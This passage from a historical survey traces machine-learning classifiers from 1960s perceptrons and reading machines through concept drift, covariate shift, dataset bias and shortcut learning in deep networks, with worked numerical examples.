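l + g ≤ θ ("I love gay people")

h + r ≤ θ ("I hate racists").

Adding the first two inequalities gives h + l + g + r > 2θ, and adding the last two gives h + l + g + r ≤ 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold lets the filter get all four sentences right, although it can get any three right.

Maron's formula would do even worse if the four sentences were equally common. Each of "hate", "love", "gay" and "racists" would occur equally often in flagged and unflagged comments, so only pairs of words would distinguish them, and the formula would give every sentence a 50% chance of deserving a flag.

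One more feature solves the problem. The filter starts every comment at 1, subtracts 1 for "love" and 1 for "racists", and adds 2 if both words are present. It flags a comment if the total is above 0.5.

| Sentence | Start | "love" | "racists" | Both words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I hate gay people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I love gay people | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I hate racists | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
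| I love racists | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In Minsky and Papert's terms, the property has order 2. Classifying real comments soon requires more than pairs, since "I love people who hate racists" also contains both words. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. A vocabulary of 1,000 words, about as many as Maron had before his final selection, yields 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, most of which would never occur in a few hundred abstracts.

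### Skewed weights and missing combinations

A filter may wrongly flag "I love gay people" for two different reasons. The first is skewed training data. Suppose the data consists of "I hate gay people", which is flagged, and "I love my neighbours", which is not. The words "hate" and "gay" predict the flag equally well, so training may give each a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 0.5. The filter then flags any comment containing "gay". The developer can correct this by adding enough unflagged examples of "I love gay people", so that training has to lower the weight of "gay" and rely on "hate".

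In the second case, the filter also has to classify the two sentences about racists. This requires a combination of features that the filter lacks, and no amount of data will supply it. If "I love racists" makes up 1% of the comments, a filter that uses single words can misclassify it and still score 99%. Collecting more examples until all four sentences are equally common only exposes the problem, by lowering the best possible score to 75%.

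Retraining a filter on balanced data often shows whether its errors come from its weights or from a missing feature. If the errors disappear, the weights were at fault. If they only move from one sentence to another, the filter probably lacks a feature it needs. Both faults can occur together, and the bias against identity terms measured in later comment filters could likewise come from either or both.

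Bar-Hillel, Minsky and Papert were concerned with missing combinations and missing knowledge. Minsky and Papert's theorems apply to the best weights anyone could choose, so they do not depend on how the training examples were collected. For the same reason, they cannot be used to predict the failures with the stained sheets or the sunny photographs, where a machine has a usable feature but learns to rely on a different one.

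### What a second layer of units can and cannot do

The theorems apply to machines that make one round of limited tests and add up the results. A network with more layers can build its own combinations. For the four sentences, one unit could switch on when "hate" and "gay" are both present, a second when "love" and "racists" are both present, and a final unit could flag the comment if either is on. Each unit only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

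Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper discusses one such machine, designed by the physicist Augusto Gamba, in which every intermediate unit is itself a small perceptron that can look at the whole picture. It easily decides whether the number of black points is odd, which no machine with limited tests can do. They expected that even this design would need an exponentially growing number of units to decide whether a figure is connected. Papert later made fun of the idea that the two of them had set out to destroy neural networks. In *One AI or Many?* he tells it as a fairy tale, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

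The reply that multilayer networks escape the theorems is therefore correct about what a network can represent, but training still has to find the right weights. Suppose the training comments include every sentence except "I love racists". The unit for "hate" and "gay" then labels all of them correctly by itself. A rule that uses both units would fit the training comments equally well and also catch "I love racists". But a network with room for the second unit has no errors left to correct, so nothing in training leads it to form that unit, and it will let the missing sentence through.

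A few examples of the missing sentence may not be enough either, because a large network can memorise them, as the bird classifier of Sagawa and colleagues presumably did with its few waterbirds on land. For a multilayer network, adding data can therefore solve the problem of a missing combination, provided the data contains enough varied examples of it.

*Perceptrons* makes a related point about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Mathematicians had proved that the standard training procedure would eventually find correct weights if any existed. Minsky and Papert replied that trying every possible setting would eventually find them too, so what matters is how long training takes. They showed that for some geometric properties, this time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the grid. They concluded that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant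 prior structure".

A program by their student Patrick Winston, described in the 1968–1969 report, had such structure. It learned what an arch is from line drawings of blocks. After one example of an arch, it received a similar arrangement in which the two supports touched, labeled as not an arch. It compared the two descriptions, found the difference and added the rule that the supports must not touch. One counterexample was enough because Winston had already given the program ways to describe contact and support. The concept it formed still depended on the choice and order of examples, and was not always the one the experimenter intended.

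## Choosing features and testing them on other people's data, 1962 to 1974

Winston decided in advance how his program would describe an arch. Designers of reading machines also had to decide which features to measure, and they usually relied on intuition. When two laboratories disagreed about the best features, their published error rates seldom showed which was right, because each laboratory had tested its machine on characters it had collected itself.

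### Error rates from different laboratories

John Munson worked in the Stanford Research Institute group that tried to read handwritten FORTRAN. He divided the job into five stages: preparing the data, getting it into the machine, preprocessing, classification and context analysis. According to Mendon-Plasek, Munson thought that changing one stage greatly affected what the others had to do. A 10% error rate might come from a good classifier reading careless handwriting or a poor one reading neat handwriting. Chow's costs gave engineers a common unit for different kinds of mistake, but they could not correct for differences in the handwriting. Few sponsors paid for common standards, and many cared more about cost than accuracy.

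Mendon-Plasek describes a worse difficulty, in which two data sets might have opposite feature values for the same letter. Suppose programmers at one laboratory put a slash through the zero to distinguish it from the letter O, while those at another put the slash through the letter. A machine that reads any slashed character as a zero may get both characters right every time at the first laboratory and wrong every time at the second. In an equal mixture of the two laboratories' data, the slash alone doesn't help to tell the characters apart, but it identifies them perfectly for anyone who knows which laboratory the sheet came from. The machine's mistakes at the second laboratory are context failures, and more data from the first would not prevent them.

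Arguments about whose method was better had begun by 1961. Three of the five works from that year listed in the *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory*, a bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website, bear on these arguments. Bledsoe published further results on his method of grouping photocells, and W. H. Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published further comments on it. In the title of his paper, Leonard Uhr warned against concluding that a method was inferior to one to which it was "guaranteed to be superior". In 1968 Munson and his colleagues published *Experiments with Highleyman's Data*. Using somebody else's characters removed one reason for disagreement, because researchers could test two methods on the same handwriting.

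### Separate samples for design and testing

Highleyman examined the testing procedure in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962). Experimenters usually estimated a machine's error rate by the proportion of held-out samples it misread. He asked how good this estimate was and how much a larger test would improve it.

If a machine misreads a fraction p of n independent test characters, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is

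p ± 2√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 10 errors in 100 characters, the interval for the error rate runs from 4% to 16%, and for 100 errors in 1,000 it narrows to about 8% to 12%. A laboratory that reported 10% errors on 100 characters therefore had little reason to claim a better result than one that reported 14%. Highleyman calculated such intervals for various published results.

He treated separately the case where the experimenter knows how common each class is. Suppose a machine misreads 20% of A's and 4% of O's. On a test with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 12%. If A's make up 80% of the characters in actual use, its error rate there is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4%, or 16.8%.

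Highleyman also asked how to divide a fixed number of samples between design and testing, and concluded that at least half should go to testing. Laveen Kanal, one of the engineers behind Philco's tank detector, later wrote *Patterns in Pattern Recognition* (1974), the survey that opens Agrawala's collection. In it he reported that Highleyman's analysis rested on "shaky assumptions".

Kanal wrote that by the end of 1968, the usual advice was to leave out one sample, design the machine on the rest, test it on the missing one, and repeat this for every sample. This uses the data well but requires 300 rounds of training for 300 samples. In 1973, Toussaint and Sharpe instead held out a tenth of their 300 samples at a time and averaged the resulting error rate with the rate on the training data. This gave essentially the same estimate with 11 rounds of training.

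These methods reduce the uncertainty from small samples, but they do not reveal a shortcut. In the valley of sheep and goats, the confidence interval for the background rule's accuracy is 93.6% to 96.4%, but the rule is only 50% accurate on other farms.

### Testing on people the machine had never met

Munson's own experiment used a stricter test. His group scanned handwritten FORTRAN characters with a television camera, turning each into a grid of 24 by 24 black or white cells. Twelve people supplied three alphabets each for training. The machine had three sets of 85 weights for every character, presumably to allow for different ways of writing it. The group tested the machine on alphabets from four other people, and it identified 80% of the characters correctly. Munson thought he could raise this to 85%, or at best perhaps 90%.

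Testing on new people matters because a person's writing habits recur. Suppose one of the twelve writes a 7 that looks like most people's 1. The machine is trained on three of her 7's and can use some of its weights to fit them. If she then writes a fourth alphabet for the test, the machine may read her 7 correctly, and this will count as a success. But the next stranger will have a different peculiarity, for which the machine has no weights. Leaving out one character at a time has the same weakness, since the writer's other characters remain in the training data. To estimate how the machine will do with strangers, the experimenter has to keep everything a test writer wrote out of the training data.

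Because each writer repeats the same habits, the usual confidence interval is also too narrow. Suppose, to invent some figures, that four test writers contribute 150 characters each and the machine reads 90%, 85%, 80% and 65% of them correctly. The average is 80%, and the formula for 600 independent characters gives an interval of about 77% to 83%. But replacing the last writer with one as legible as the first would raise the average to 86%. For predicting performance on new people, Munson's test was closer to a sample of four than to a sample of several hundred.

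His training data did have one strength that the photographs in the tank legend lacked. Every writer produced the whole alphabet, so a machine could not use pen thickness to identify a character. If six people had written only letters and the other six only digits, a machine might have learned to distinguish the pens instead of the characters.

However, testing on new writers could not expose a cue that came from the camera or the coding sheets, because those stayed the same. Finding such a cue requires data that another group collected with its own equipment, as in the tests across photograph collections that researchers published in 2011.

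### Why an extra measurement can lower accuracy

Munson's machine had 255 weights for each character but only 36 training examples of it. An engineer disappointed with 80% accuracy might still have been tempted to add features. In *On the Mean Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers* (1968), Gordon Hughes of the electronics company Autonetics studied how adding features affects accuracy.

Hughes considered two classes and a measurement with n possible values. If the machine measures several features, n counts every combination of their values, so three yes-or-no features give n = 8. Each class has its own probability of producing each value. The machine estimates these probabilities by counting training examples, then assigns each value to the class that seems more likely to produce it. Hughes treated all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely and calculated the average accuracy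 over all of them.

For two equally common classes, a machine that somehow knew the true probabilities would have an average accuracy of

(3n − 2)/(4n − 2).

This rises from 50% when n = 1 towards 75% as n grows, so for such a machine more detail always helps. With one training example of each class, the same model gives an average accuracy of

1/2 + (n − 1)/(2n(n + 1)).

| Possible values, n | Accuracy with known probabilities | Accuracy after one example of each class |
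|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 74.9% | 50.5% |

The second machine stores the values that its one A and its one O produced, and it has to guess when a letter produces any other value. With 100 possible values, a new letter rarely produces either stored value.

More training examples delay the decline in accuracy but don't prevent it. Hughes found that the best n, the number of possible feature combinations, was 8 for 100 training examples, 17 for 500 and 23 for 1,000. Four yes-or-no features have 16 combinations and five have 32, so in his model even 1,000 examples are enough for only four or five such features. He pointed out that ten measurements with ten values each would give 10 billion combinations. A designer would have to merge nearly all of them before estimating anything.

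These numbers don't reliably predict how actual machines perform. Hughes's average includes problems in which similar measurements have unrelated meanings, whereas in practice a slightly wider A is usually still an A. Measuring in too much detail can also reduce accuracy only slightly. Hughes applied his model to a classifier that used the density of edges to separate industrial from residential areas in aerial photographs, with 315 samples and 32 possible values. The model's average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 72.9% at the best number of values. Kenneth Abend and Thomas Harley of Philco-Ford agreed that performance peaks, as experimenters had long observed, but thought that in practice it peaked at a much higher level of detail.

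Abend and Harley (1969) also corrected Hughes's rule for classifying from the counts. In his graphs for classes of unequal frequency, the rule made a machine with too many measurements less accurate than one that always chose the more common class. Suppose the training data consists of 2 examples of a rare class and 8 of a common one, spread over 100 possible values. If a value has occurred only once, in the rare class, Hughes's rule assigns it to that class. Abend and Harley added 1 to every count and the number of possible values, here 100, to each class's total. The rare class then scores 0.2 × 2/102, or 0.004, and the common class scores 0.8 × 1/108, or 0.007, so the value is assigned to the common class. With this rule, average accuracy never falls below that of always choosing the more common class.

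Knowing something about the features can help more than a better way of counting. If ten yes-or-no features are independent within each of two classes, the machine has to estimate only 20 probabilities, instead of the 2,046 in the full table of combinations. B. Chandrasekaran showed in 1971 that in a case of this kind, average accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as the designer adds features, even with a training set of fixed size. He conjectured that independence always has this effect, which was wrong. But his result for this case helps to explain why a formula like Maron's, which treats words as independent, can do well even though they aren't.

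A held-out test would expose Hughes's problem, but not that of the stained sheets. Suppose a machine learns from five A's and five O's, using 1,000 features that are really coin tosses. On average, about two of those features will separate the ten letters perfectly by chance. They will not reliably separate held-out letters, because each new letter gets new coin tosses.

### The best pair without the second-best feature

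A designer cannot keep every feature, and the obvious way to choose is to score each one separately and keep the best. Selfridge's program judged its sequences of operations this way. The statistician W. G. Cochran showed in 1962 that the method works for independent measurements that follow bell curves of equal width in both classes. Elashoff, Elashoff and Goldman (1967), in *On the choice of variables in classification problems with dichotomous variables*, found that it can fail for features that are either present or absent.

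Their example has three independent features and two equally common classes, here called O and A.

| Feature | Present in O's | Present in A's | Error rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 95% | 3.5% |
| Second | 4% | 90% | 7.0% |
| Third | 1% | 80% | 10.5% |

The first and second features together give an error rate of 3.2%. The first and third give 2.0%, although the third is the worst on its own.

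Among 1,000 O's and 1,000 A's, the first feature alone causes 70 errors. It is missing from 50 A's, which the machine classifies as O's, and present in 20 O's, which it classifies as A's. Adding another feature helps only if it corrects some of these errors. If the machine also classifies a letter as A whenever the second feature is present, it recovers 45 of the 50 missed A's but misreads another 39 O's, a net reduction of only 6 errors. With the third feature instead, it recovers 40 A's and misreads about 10 additional O's, a net reduction of 30. The third feature is more useful because it is rarely present in an O. It misses many A's, but the first feature has already caught most of those.

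Toussaint summed up the result by saying that the best two measurements "are not the two best", even when the measurements are independent. Choosing the best single feature and then its best partner would find the right pair here. In general, only a search through all the combinations is certain to find the best set, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from a hundred.

### Three sheets of paper and the ugly duckling

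The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that without a prior preference among features, no two things are more alike than any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

One sheet is stained and shows an A, another is clean and shows an A, and a third is clean and shows an O. A property here is any predicate, including one that is true of every sheet or of none. Each sheet either has a given property or lacks it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities.

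| Property | A, stained | A, clean | O, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an A | yes | yes | no |
| Is on clean paper | no | yes | yes |
| Is on stained paper or is an O | yes | no | yes |
| Is on stained paper | yes | no | no |
| Is an A on clean paper | no | yes | no |
| Is an O | no | no | yes |
| Is a sheet of paper | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a goat | no | no | no |

The two A's share two properties, being an A and being a sheet of paper. The two clean sheets also share two, being clean and being a sheet of paper. The stained A and the O share two as well, being a sheet of paper and being "on stained paper or an O". With N objects, every pair shares 2^(N − 2) properties, because a property that both have may or may not apply to each of the other N − 2 objects.

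The property "on stained paper or an O" looks artificial only because English has separate words for letters and stains. If a language had the word "blick" for this property and no word for A, its speakers would have to describe an A as "on stained paper or not blick", which is just as clumsy. We cannot tell which vocabulary to prefer by counting properties.

Labels help only partly. Suppose the machine is told that the stained A belongs to the class "A" and that the O does not. Of the eight properties, only "is an A" and "is on stained paper" fit both labels, and they classify the A on clean paper differently. In this smallest form of the stained-sheets problem, the data alone cannot determine which feature matters, because both have been equally successful so far.

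The standard reply is that every learner has a bias, meaning that it prefers some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. Selfridge's program, for example, could not consider most of the properties a sheet might have, because it was limited to a few operations. Since no learning machine treats all properties alike, the theorem does not prove that learning is impossible, but it does imply that success depends on whether the bias suits the problem. A learner is more likely to use the letter than the stain if it is biased towards the shapes of strokes rather than towards counting blobs.

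Some researchers recognised that they relied on more than evidence. A paper in the 1969 conference volume *Methodologies of Pattern Recognition*, edited by Watanabe, attributed the ambiguity of induction to "extra-evidential factors". According to Mendon-Plasek, it argued that one of two equally well confirmed hypotheses may be more credible because it fits better with the rest of a theory. For the stained sheets, the relevant theory is that people make letters with pen strokes. The machine could not learn this from the sheets.

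### The search for limits

In the preface to that volume, Watanabe called pattern recognition one of the most ambitious scientific ventures of the century. He also wanted researchers to find out where it would stop working. Louis Fein had made a similar request in *Impotence Principles for Machine Intelligence*, the closing paper in the proceedings of a 1966 workshop. An impotence principle is a statement that something cannot be done. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, rules out certain engines. Fein thought that such principles were the most secure part of scientific knowledge and that people working on computers and automata had ignored this.

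Minsky and Papert's theorem about connectedness comes close to what Fein asked for, because it rules out a whole family of machines whatever their weights. Watanabe's theorem rules out even more, but its breadth makes it less useful to an engineer, because it applies equally to a machine that reads well and one that responds to stains.

In the 1971 paper *A 'Crisis' in the Theory of Pattern Recognition*, the Russian scientist Alexander Lerner asked what was left to discover now that learning, which had once seemed a mysterious ability of living things, had become the minimisation of a loss function. He observed that physicists do not choose a true theory by the facts alone. He argued that a machine likewise needed "a priori orderliness" to choose among the rules that minimised errors on its examples. Lerner correctly identified the need for a bias, but as Mendon-Plasek reports it, his proposal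 includes no test for telling a good ordering from a bad one.

Kanal's 1974 survey was more practical. More than 500 articles on pattern recognition had appeared in English-language engineering journals since 1968, and most of the published research was about techniques. Authors typically showed that a new algorithm worked well on a small data set. For two decades, handwritten or printed characters had been the favourite material for these "show and tell" experiments, as Kanal called them. He was also dissatisfied with attempts to compare methods, such as a study that tried to rank eight classification procedures by seven reasonable-looking conditions but revealed little about which was better.

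He also objected to elaborate mathematical methods for choosing features, because the measurements they started from had "nothing optimal" about them and had been chosen by convention, intuition or knowledge of the problem. He recommended going back and forth between features and classifier, with a person examining the data at each stage. He most praised Judith Prewitt's work on white blood cells, in which she and her colleagues spent years on a single application with good access to laboratory data.

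Kanal identified small, convenient data sets and arbitrary starting features as faults, and both still matter. He mainly worried that results from such data were unconvincing, and he did not describe a machine that scores well because of how someone collected its examples. He welcomed a new effort by the IEEE Computer Society to share standard data sets. Shared data would let laboratories compare their error rates, but if the A's in the shared collection were on stained paper, a machine that detected the stain would score best in every laboratory.

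## Hidden contexts and data-set bias, 1986 to 2011

Laboratories that share a data set all study classifiers under the same conditions, but the conditions in which people use a classifier may change from month to month. In the 1980s, machine learning researchers began to build programs that could detect such changes and revise what they had learned.

### Rules that change with an unseen context

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, gave the example of a fox hunting rabbits whose coats turn brown in summer and lose the colour in winter. When its idea of a rabbit fails, the fox has to work out whether the failure was an accident or the rabbits have changed. Schlimmer and Granger called the second case concept drift.

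Their program, STAGGER, learns from one labelled example at a time. For each feature it keeps two numbers:

LS = P(feature present | positive example) / P(feature present | negative example)

LN = P(feature absent | positive example) / P(feature absent | negative example)

If a feature occurs in 30% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, its LS is 3 and its LN is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. To classify a new example, STAGGER starts with the overall odds of a positive example and multiplies them by the LS of each feature present and the LN of each feature absent.

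This works much like Maron's formula for sorting abstracts, and on its own it could not sort the four sentences about love and hate either. STAGGER therefore also builds combinations of features. After a false alarm it tries joining two with "and", and after a miss it tries "or". It keeps a combination that predicts better than its parts, and brings the parts back if the combination later starts to fail.

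Schlimmer and Granger tested STAGGER on objects with three possible sizes, colours and shapes. At first the positive examples were the small red objects, then those that were green or circular, and finally those that were medium or large. The first two definitions classify 16 of the 27 possible objects differently. A small red square, for instance, changes from positive to negative although it looks the same. STAGGER's accuracy fell at each change, then recovered as the program learned the new definition. Recovery took longer when the program had received more than four times as much training on each definition. Schlimmer and Granger had expected this from studies showing that animals also find a habit harder to change after long training.

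In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (1994; published in a journal in 1996), Widmer and Kubat attributed changes in what a concept means to a context hidden from the learner. "Mild weather", for example, means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. Their FLORA programs learn only from a window of recent examples. If accuracy drops or the rules suddenly become complicated, the program treats this as a sign of a new context and discards the oldest fifth of the window.

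The FLORA experiments used STAGGER's three definitions, changed the definition after every 40 examples, and measured accuracy on 100 separate test objects after each example. FLORA2's accuracy, averaged over ten runs, fell sharply at each change but soon approached 100% again. FLORA3 also stored old rules for reuse, and it usually recovered faster than FLORA2 when the three definitions recurred. But it typically stored between four and seven contexts when there were only three, and it sometimes brought back the wrong one. It also treated wrong labels as a change of context. FLORA4 handled wrong labels better because it kept a rule that was right often enough, even if a few examples contradicted it.

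These programs can correct a context failure only after making mistakes, and only if somebody supplies the right answer soon afterwards. A fox hunting rabbits gets feedback quickly, but a machine that screens aerial photographs may never get any about the tanks it missed.

### Features that are useless alone

Peter Turney, of Canada's National Research Council, studied data in which the context is recorded. In *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, he calls a feature primary if knowing its value alone changes the probability of some class. In symbols, X is primary if P(Y = y | X = x) differs from P(Y = y) for some x and y. A contextual feature changes the probability only in combination with other features, and an irrelevant feature never changes it. In recognising spoken vowels, for example, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's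 hair colour is irrelevant.

His numerical example has two classes, 0 and 1, and amounts to the following for 100 cases.

| Primary feature | Contextual feature | Cases | Cases in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 16 (53%) |

The contextual feature alone predicts the class no better than a coin toss, because half of the cases are in class 1 whether its value is 0 or 1. The best rule using only the primary feature is right in 56 cases. The best rule using both features is right in 60, because a primary feature of 1 indicates class 0 when the contextual feature is 0 and class 1 when it is 1.

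An earlier version of the definitions called a feature contextual only if it still helped when the learner knew all the other features. If a data set recorded the speaker's accent twice, both copies would count as irrelevant, because neither would add anything to the other. Under the corrected version, the feature only has to help alongside at least one subset of the others. A program could in principle find contextual features this way, but there are too many subsets to check them all, and Turney had no experimental results for the method.

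The definitions describe context failures well but don't identify spurious features. In the valley of sheep and goats, grass raises the probability of a sheep from 50% to 95%, which makes it a primary feature. Whether a feature is primary or contextual also depends on the mixture of data. The slash through the zero is primary in data from a single laboratory but contextual in an equal mixture of data from two laboratories with opposite habits.

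### Five ways to use the context

Turney's *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features* lists five strategies. He credits four to a 1990 paper by Katz, Gately and Collins and adds the last himself. One of his examples is using a thermometer to tell sick people from healthy ones when some have just woken up and others have just exercised.

| Strategy | With the thermometer |
|---|---|
| Normalise by context | Compare each reading with what is usual after sleep or after exercise |
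| Add the context as an input | Give the classifier both the temperature and whether the person has exercised |
| Choose a classifier by context | Train one classifier for rested people and another for people who have exercised |
| Adjust the output | Classify by temperature, then correct the answer for exercise |
| Reweight the features | Rely less on temperature, and more on other symptoms, after exercise |

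He normalised each measurement x with the formula v = (x − μ(c))/σ(c), where μ(c) and σ(c) are the measurement's average and standard deviation in context c. Suppose healthy people's body temperatures average 36.6 °C after sleep, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 37.6 °C after exercise, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A reading of 37.5 °C then becomes 3.0 after sleep, which is alarming, and −0.25 after exercise, which is normal.

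Turney's *Robust Classification with Context-Sensitive Features* (1993) reported tests on three tasks. The figures below are for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case.

| Task | Test cases | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in aircraft engines | Engines running in warmer or colder weather than in training | 42% | 55% |
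| Eleven spoken vowels | Seven new speakers | 56% | 66% |
| Survival of hepatitis patients | Patients held out at random | 71% | 84% |

The engine test used only normalisation, and its figures are averages over several normalisation methods. With linear regression, accuracy rose from 39% to 46%. For the vowels, Turney combined normalisation by speaker, the speaker's sex as an extra input, and reweighting. Separately, they gave accuracies of 58%, 55% and 58%, so the combination helped more than the individual results would suggest. For hepatitis, normalising by age produced nearly all of the gain, while adding age as an input produced none.

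Like Munson's test on new writers, the vowel and engine tests were stricter than a random held-out test. But normalisation requires information about the new context. Turney estimated normal engine behaviour from healthy engines in a range of weather, so only the faults were new to the system. A method that used the same healthy engines but ignored the weather scored 46%, which is a fairer baseline than 42%. For the vowels, he calculated each new speaker's average from that speaker's own recordings. This worked partly because every speaker had recorded the same vowels equally often. In ordinary speech, a few sentences full of one vowel would shift the average.

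Turney suggested recovering unrecorded context from clusters of similar cases or from the order in which cases arrived. He regarded FLORA as a program that infers the context from time and uses it to choose a classifier.

### Covariate shift and the assumption behind reweighting

Statisticians developed a different remedy, which changes how much each training example counts. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs, p(x), while the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. Hidetoshi Shimodaira had shown in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) that, with enough data, the best weight for each example when the model is too simple to fit the truth is

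w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

The average loss in use is the sum of p_use(x) p(y | x) × loss over all inputs and labels. Since p_use(x) equals w(x) p_train(x), this equals the sum of p_train(x) p(y | x) × w(x) × loss, which is the weighted average loss on the training data. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) calls this "a classic trick".

Suppose a machine must read every digit by one of two rules. The first is right on 98% of digits in ink and 60% of digits in pencil, and the second is right on 90% of both. On a training set of 900 ink digits and 100 pencil digits, the first rule gets 942 right and the second gets 900. If half the digits in use are in pencil, each ink digit should have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each pencil digit a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracies are then 79% and 90%, so the machine chooses the second rule. However,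 half of the weighted result depends on only 100 digits. A machine flexible enough to learn a separate rule for pencil would not have needed the weights.

Reweighting doesn't correct for a change in the relation between input and label, as the valley's photographs show. The background and the tail disagree on 23% of photographs in the valley and on 50% elsewhere, so reweighting counts each valley photograph on which they disagree about 2.2 times (0.50/0.23) and each of the others about 0.65 times. But the background is right on 83% of the valley photographs on which the cues disagree, and counting them all more heavily doesn't change that, so the reweighted classifier still follows the background. Its weighted accuracy in the valley gives an estimate of about 91% for photographs from other farms, where its true accuracy is 50%.

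*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the full weight as

[p_use(y | x) / p_train(y | x)] × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)].

Covariate shift is the special case in which the first ratio is 1, so the developer can calculate the weights from unlabelled inputs. For the other farms, that ratio is far from 1. Goats on grass make up 2.5% of the valley's photographs and 25% of those from elsewhere, so each valley photograph of a goat on grass should have a weight of ten. To calculate that weight, the developer needs labelled photographs from the other farms, or at least needs to know how often goats stand on grass there.

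The same applies to a cue whose meaning depends on an unrecorded context. A temperature of 37.5 °C indicates illness in people who have just woken up but not in people who have just exercised, so reweighting by temperature alone cannot correct a classifier trained only on the first group. If the data includes both groups and records whether each person has exercised, p(y | x) may be the same everywhere, and reweighting can work again. Developers therefore often have to record Turney's contextual features before they can reasonably assume covariate shift.

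Even then, the weights are hard to calculate for photographs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) points out that every pixel is a feature, so the developer would have to estimate the joint distribution of all the pixels.

### Name That Dataset

By 2011, object recognition researchers had many shared collections of photographs, as Kanal had hoped. But Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, found virtually no papers that trained a system on one collection and tested it on another.

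Torralba and Efros first trained a classifier to tell which of 12 collections a photograph came from, using 1,000 photographs from each. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. The collections had different purposes, and some contained street scenes while others contained single objects. But when Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, for example, and another had many racing cars.

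They then trained systems on each of six collections and tested them on all six. The scores are average precision, which is 100 when a system ranks every example of the object above everything else.

| Task | Same collection | Other collections | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a photograph contains a car | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Locating cars within photographs | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |

Each collection served as the test equally often in both columns, so differences in difficulty between collections do not explain the fall. Two small, easy collections exaggerated it, but without them the scores still fall sharply, from 38.7 to 22.6 for the first task and from 65.1 to 47.3 for the second.

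These results show that the systems were not robust to changes in context, but not that all of them had learned shortcuts. A system trained on racing cars may miss a family car simply because its training data contained none. As Torralba and Efros remarked, no reasonable algorithm could learn otherwise from such data. Also, if every photograph in a collection shares the same style, a system cannot use that style to distinguish cars from other things in the collection.

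Another of their experiments comes closer to detecting shortcuts. They kept each collection's own cars in the test but drew the pictures without cars from all six collections. In three of the collections, the score for locating cars fell by 16% to 20%, so the system was mistaking some unfamiliar objects or backgrounds for cars. They suggested that a "lazy classifier" might recognise boats by the water unless its training data included many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats, but they did not test this remedy.

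Training data from a different collection was a poor substitute for data from the collection being tested. For recognising cars in PASCAL, one of the better collections, a training example from another collection, LabelMe, was worth about a quarter of one from PASCAL. Torralba and Efros judged existing collections "better than nothing, but not by much" for real-world use.

Torralba and Efros, with three colleagues, soon tried to use the differences between collections in training. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) gave each collection its own set of weights and learned another set common to all of them, intended for the visual world in general. This method can separate out a cue that works in one collection and fails in another, but it cannot detect a cue that misleads in the same direction in every collection. For example, Torralba and Efros had noticed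 that nearly all the mugs in an image search have their handles on the right, and several collections built from such searches would all teach a classifier to expect that.

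## Shortcut learning in deep networks and tests of the remedies, 2016 to 2026

The systems Torralba and Efros tested in 2011 used features that engineers had designed. Within a few years, deep networks, which learn their own features using many layers of adjustable units, had replaced them. These networks scored far better on held-out tests, but researchers kept finding some that did so in unintended ways.

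Geirhos and colleagues named this failure shortcut learning in 2020. They acknowledged that people had already discussed it under other terms, including covariate shift, data-set bias and the tank legend. They added a way to sort decision rules by the tests each kind can pass.

| Kind of rule | Training data | Held-out test | Data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | passes | fails | fails |
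| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes |

They also distinguished two causes of shortcut learning that earlier writers had usually treated one at a time. The data must contain a shortcut opportunity, such as grass under nearly every sheep, and the learner must tend to use the shortcut instead of the intended feature. They thought larger datasets rarely remove such opportunities.

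"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) adapts a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan to guard against flattering interpretations of models. Under the adapted rule, nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. The paper's cautionary example is an experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze. The rats had smelled the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

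Researchers still have not agreed on a single formal definition of a shortcut feature, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes.

### Newsgroups, huskies and chest X-rays

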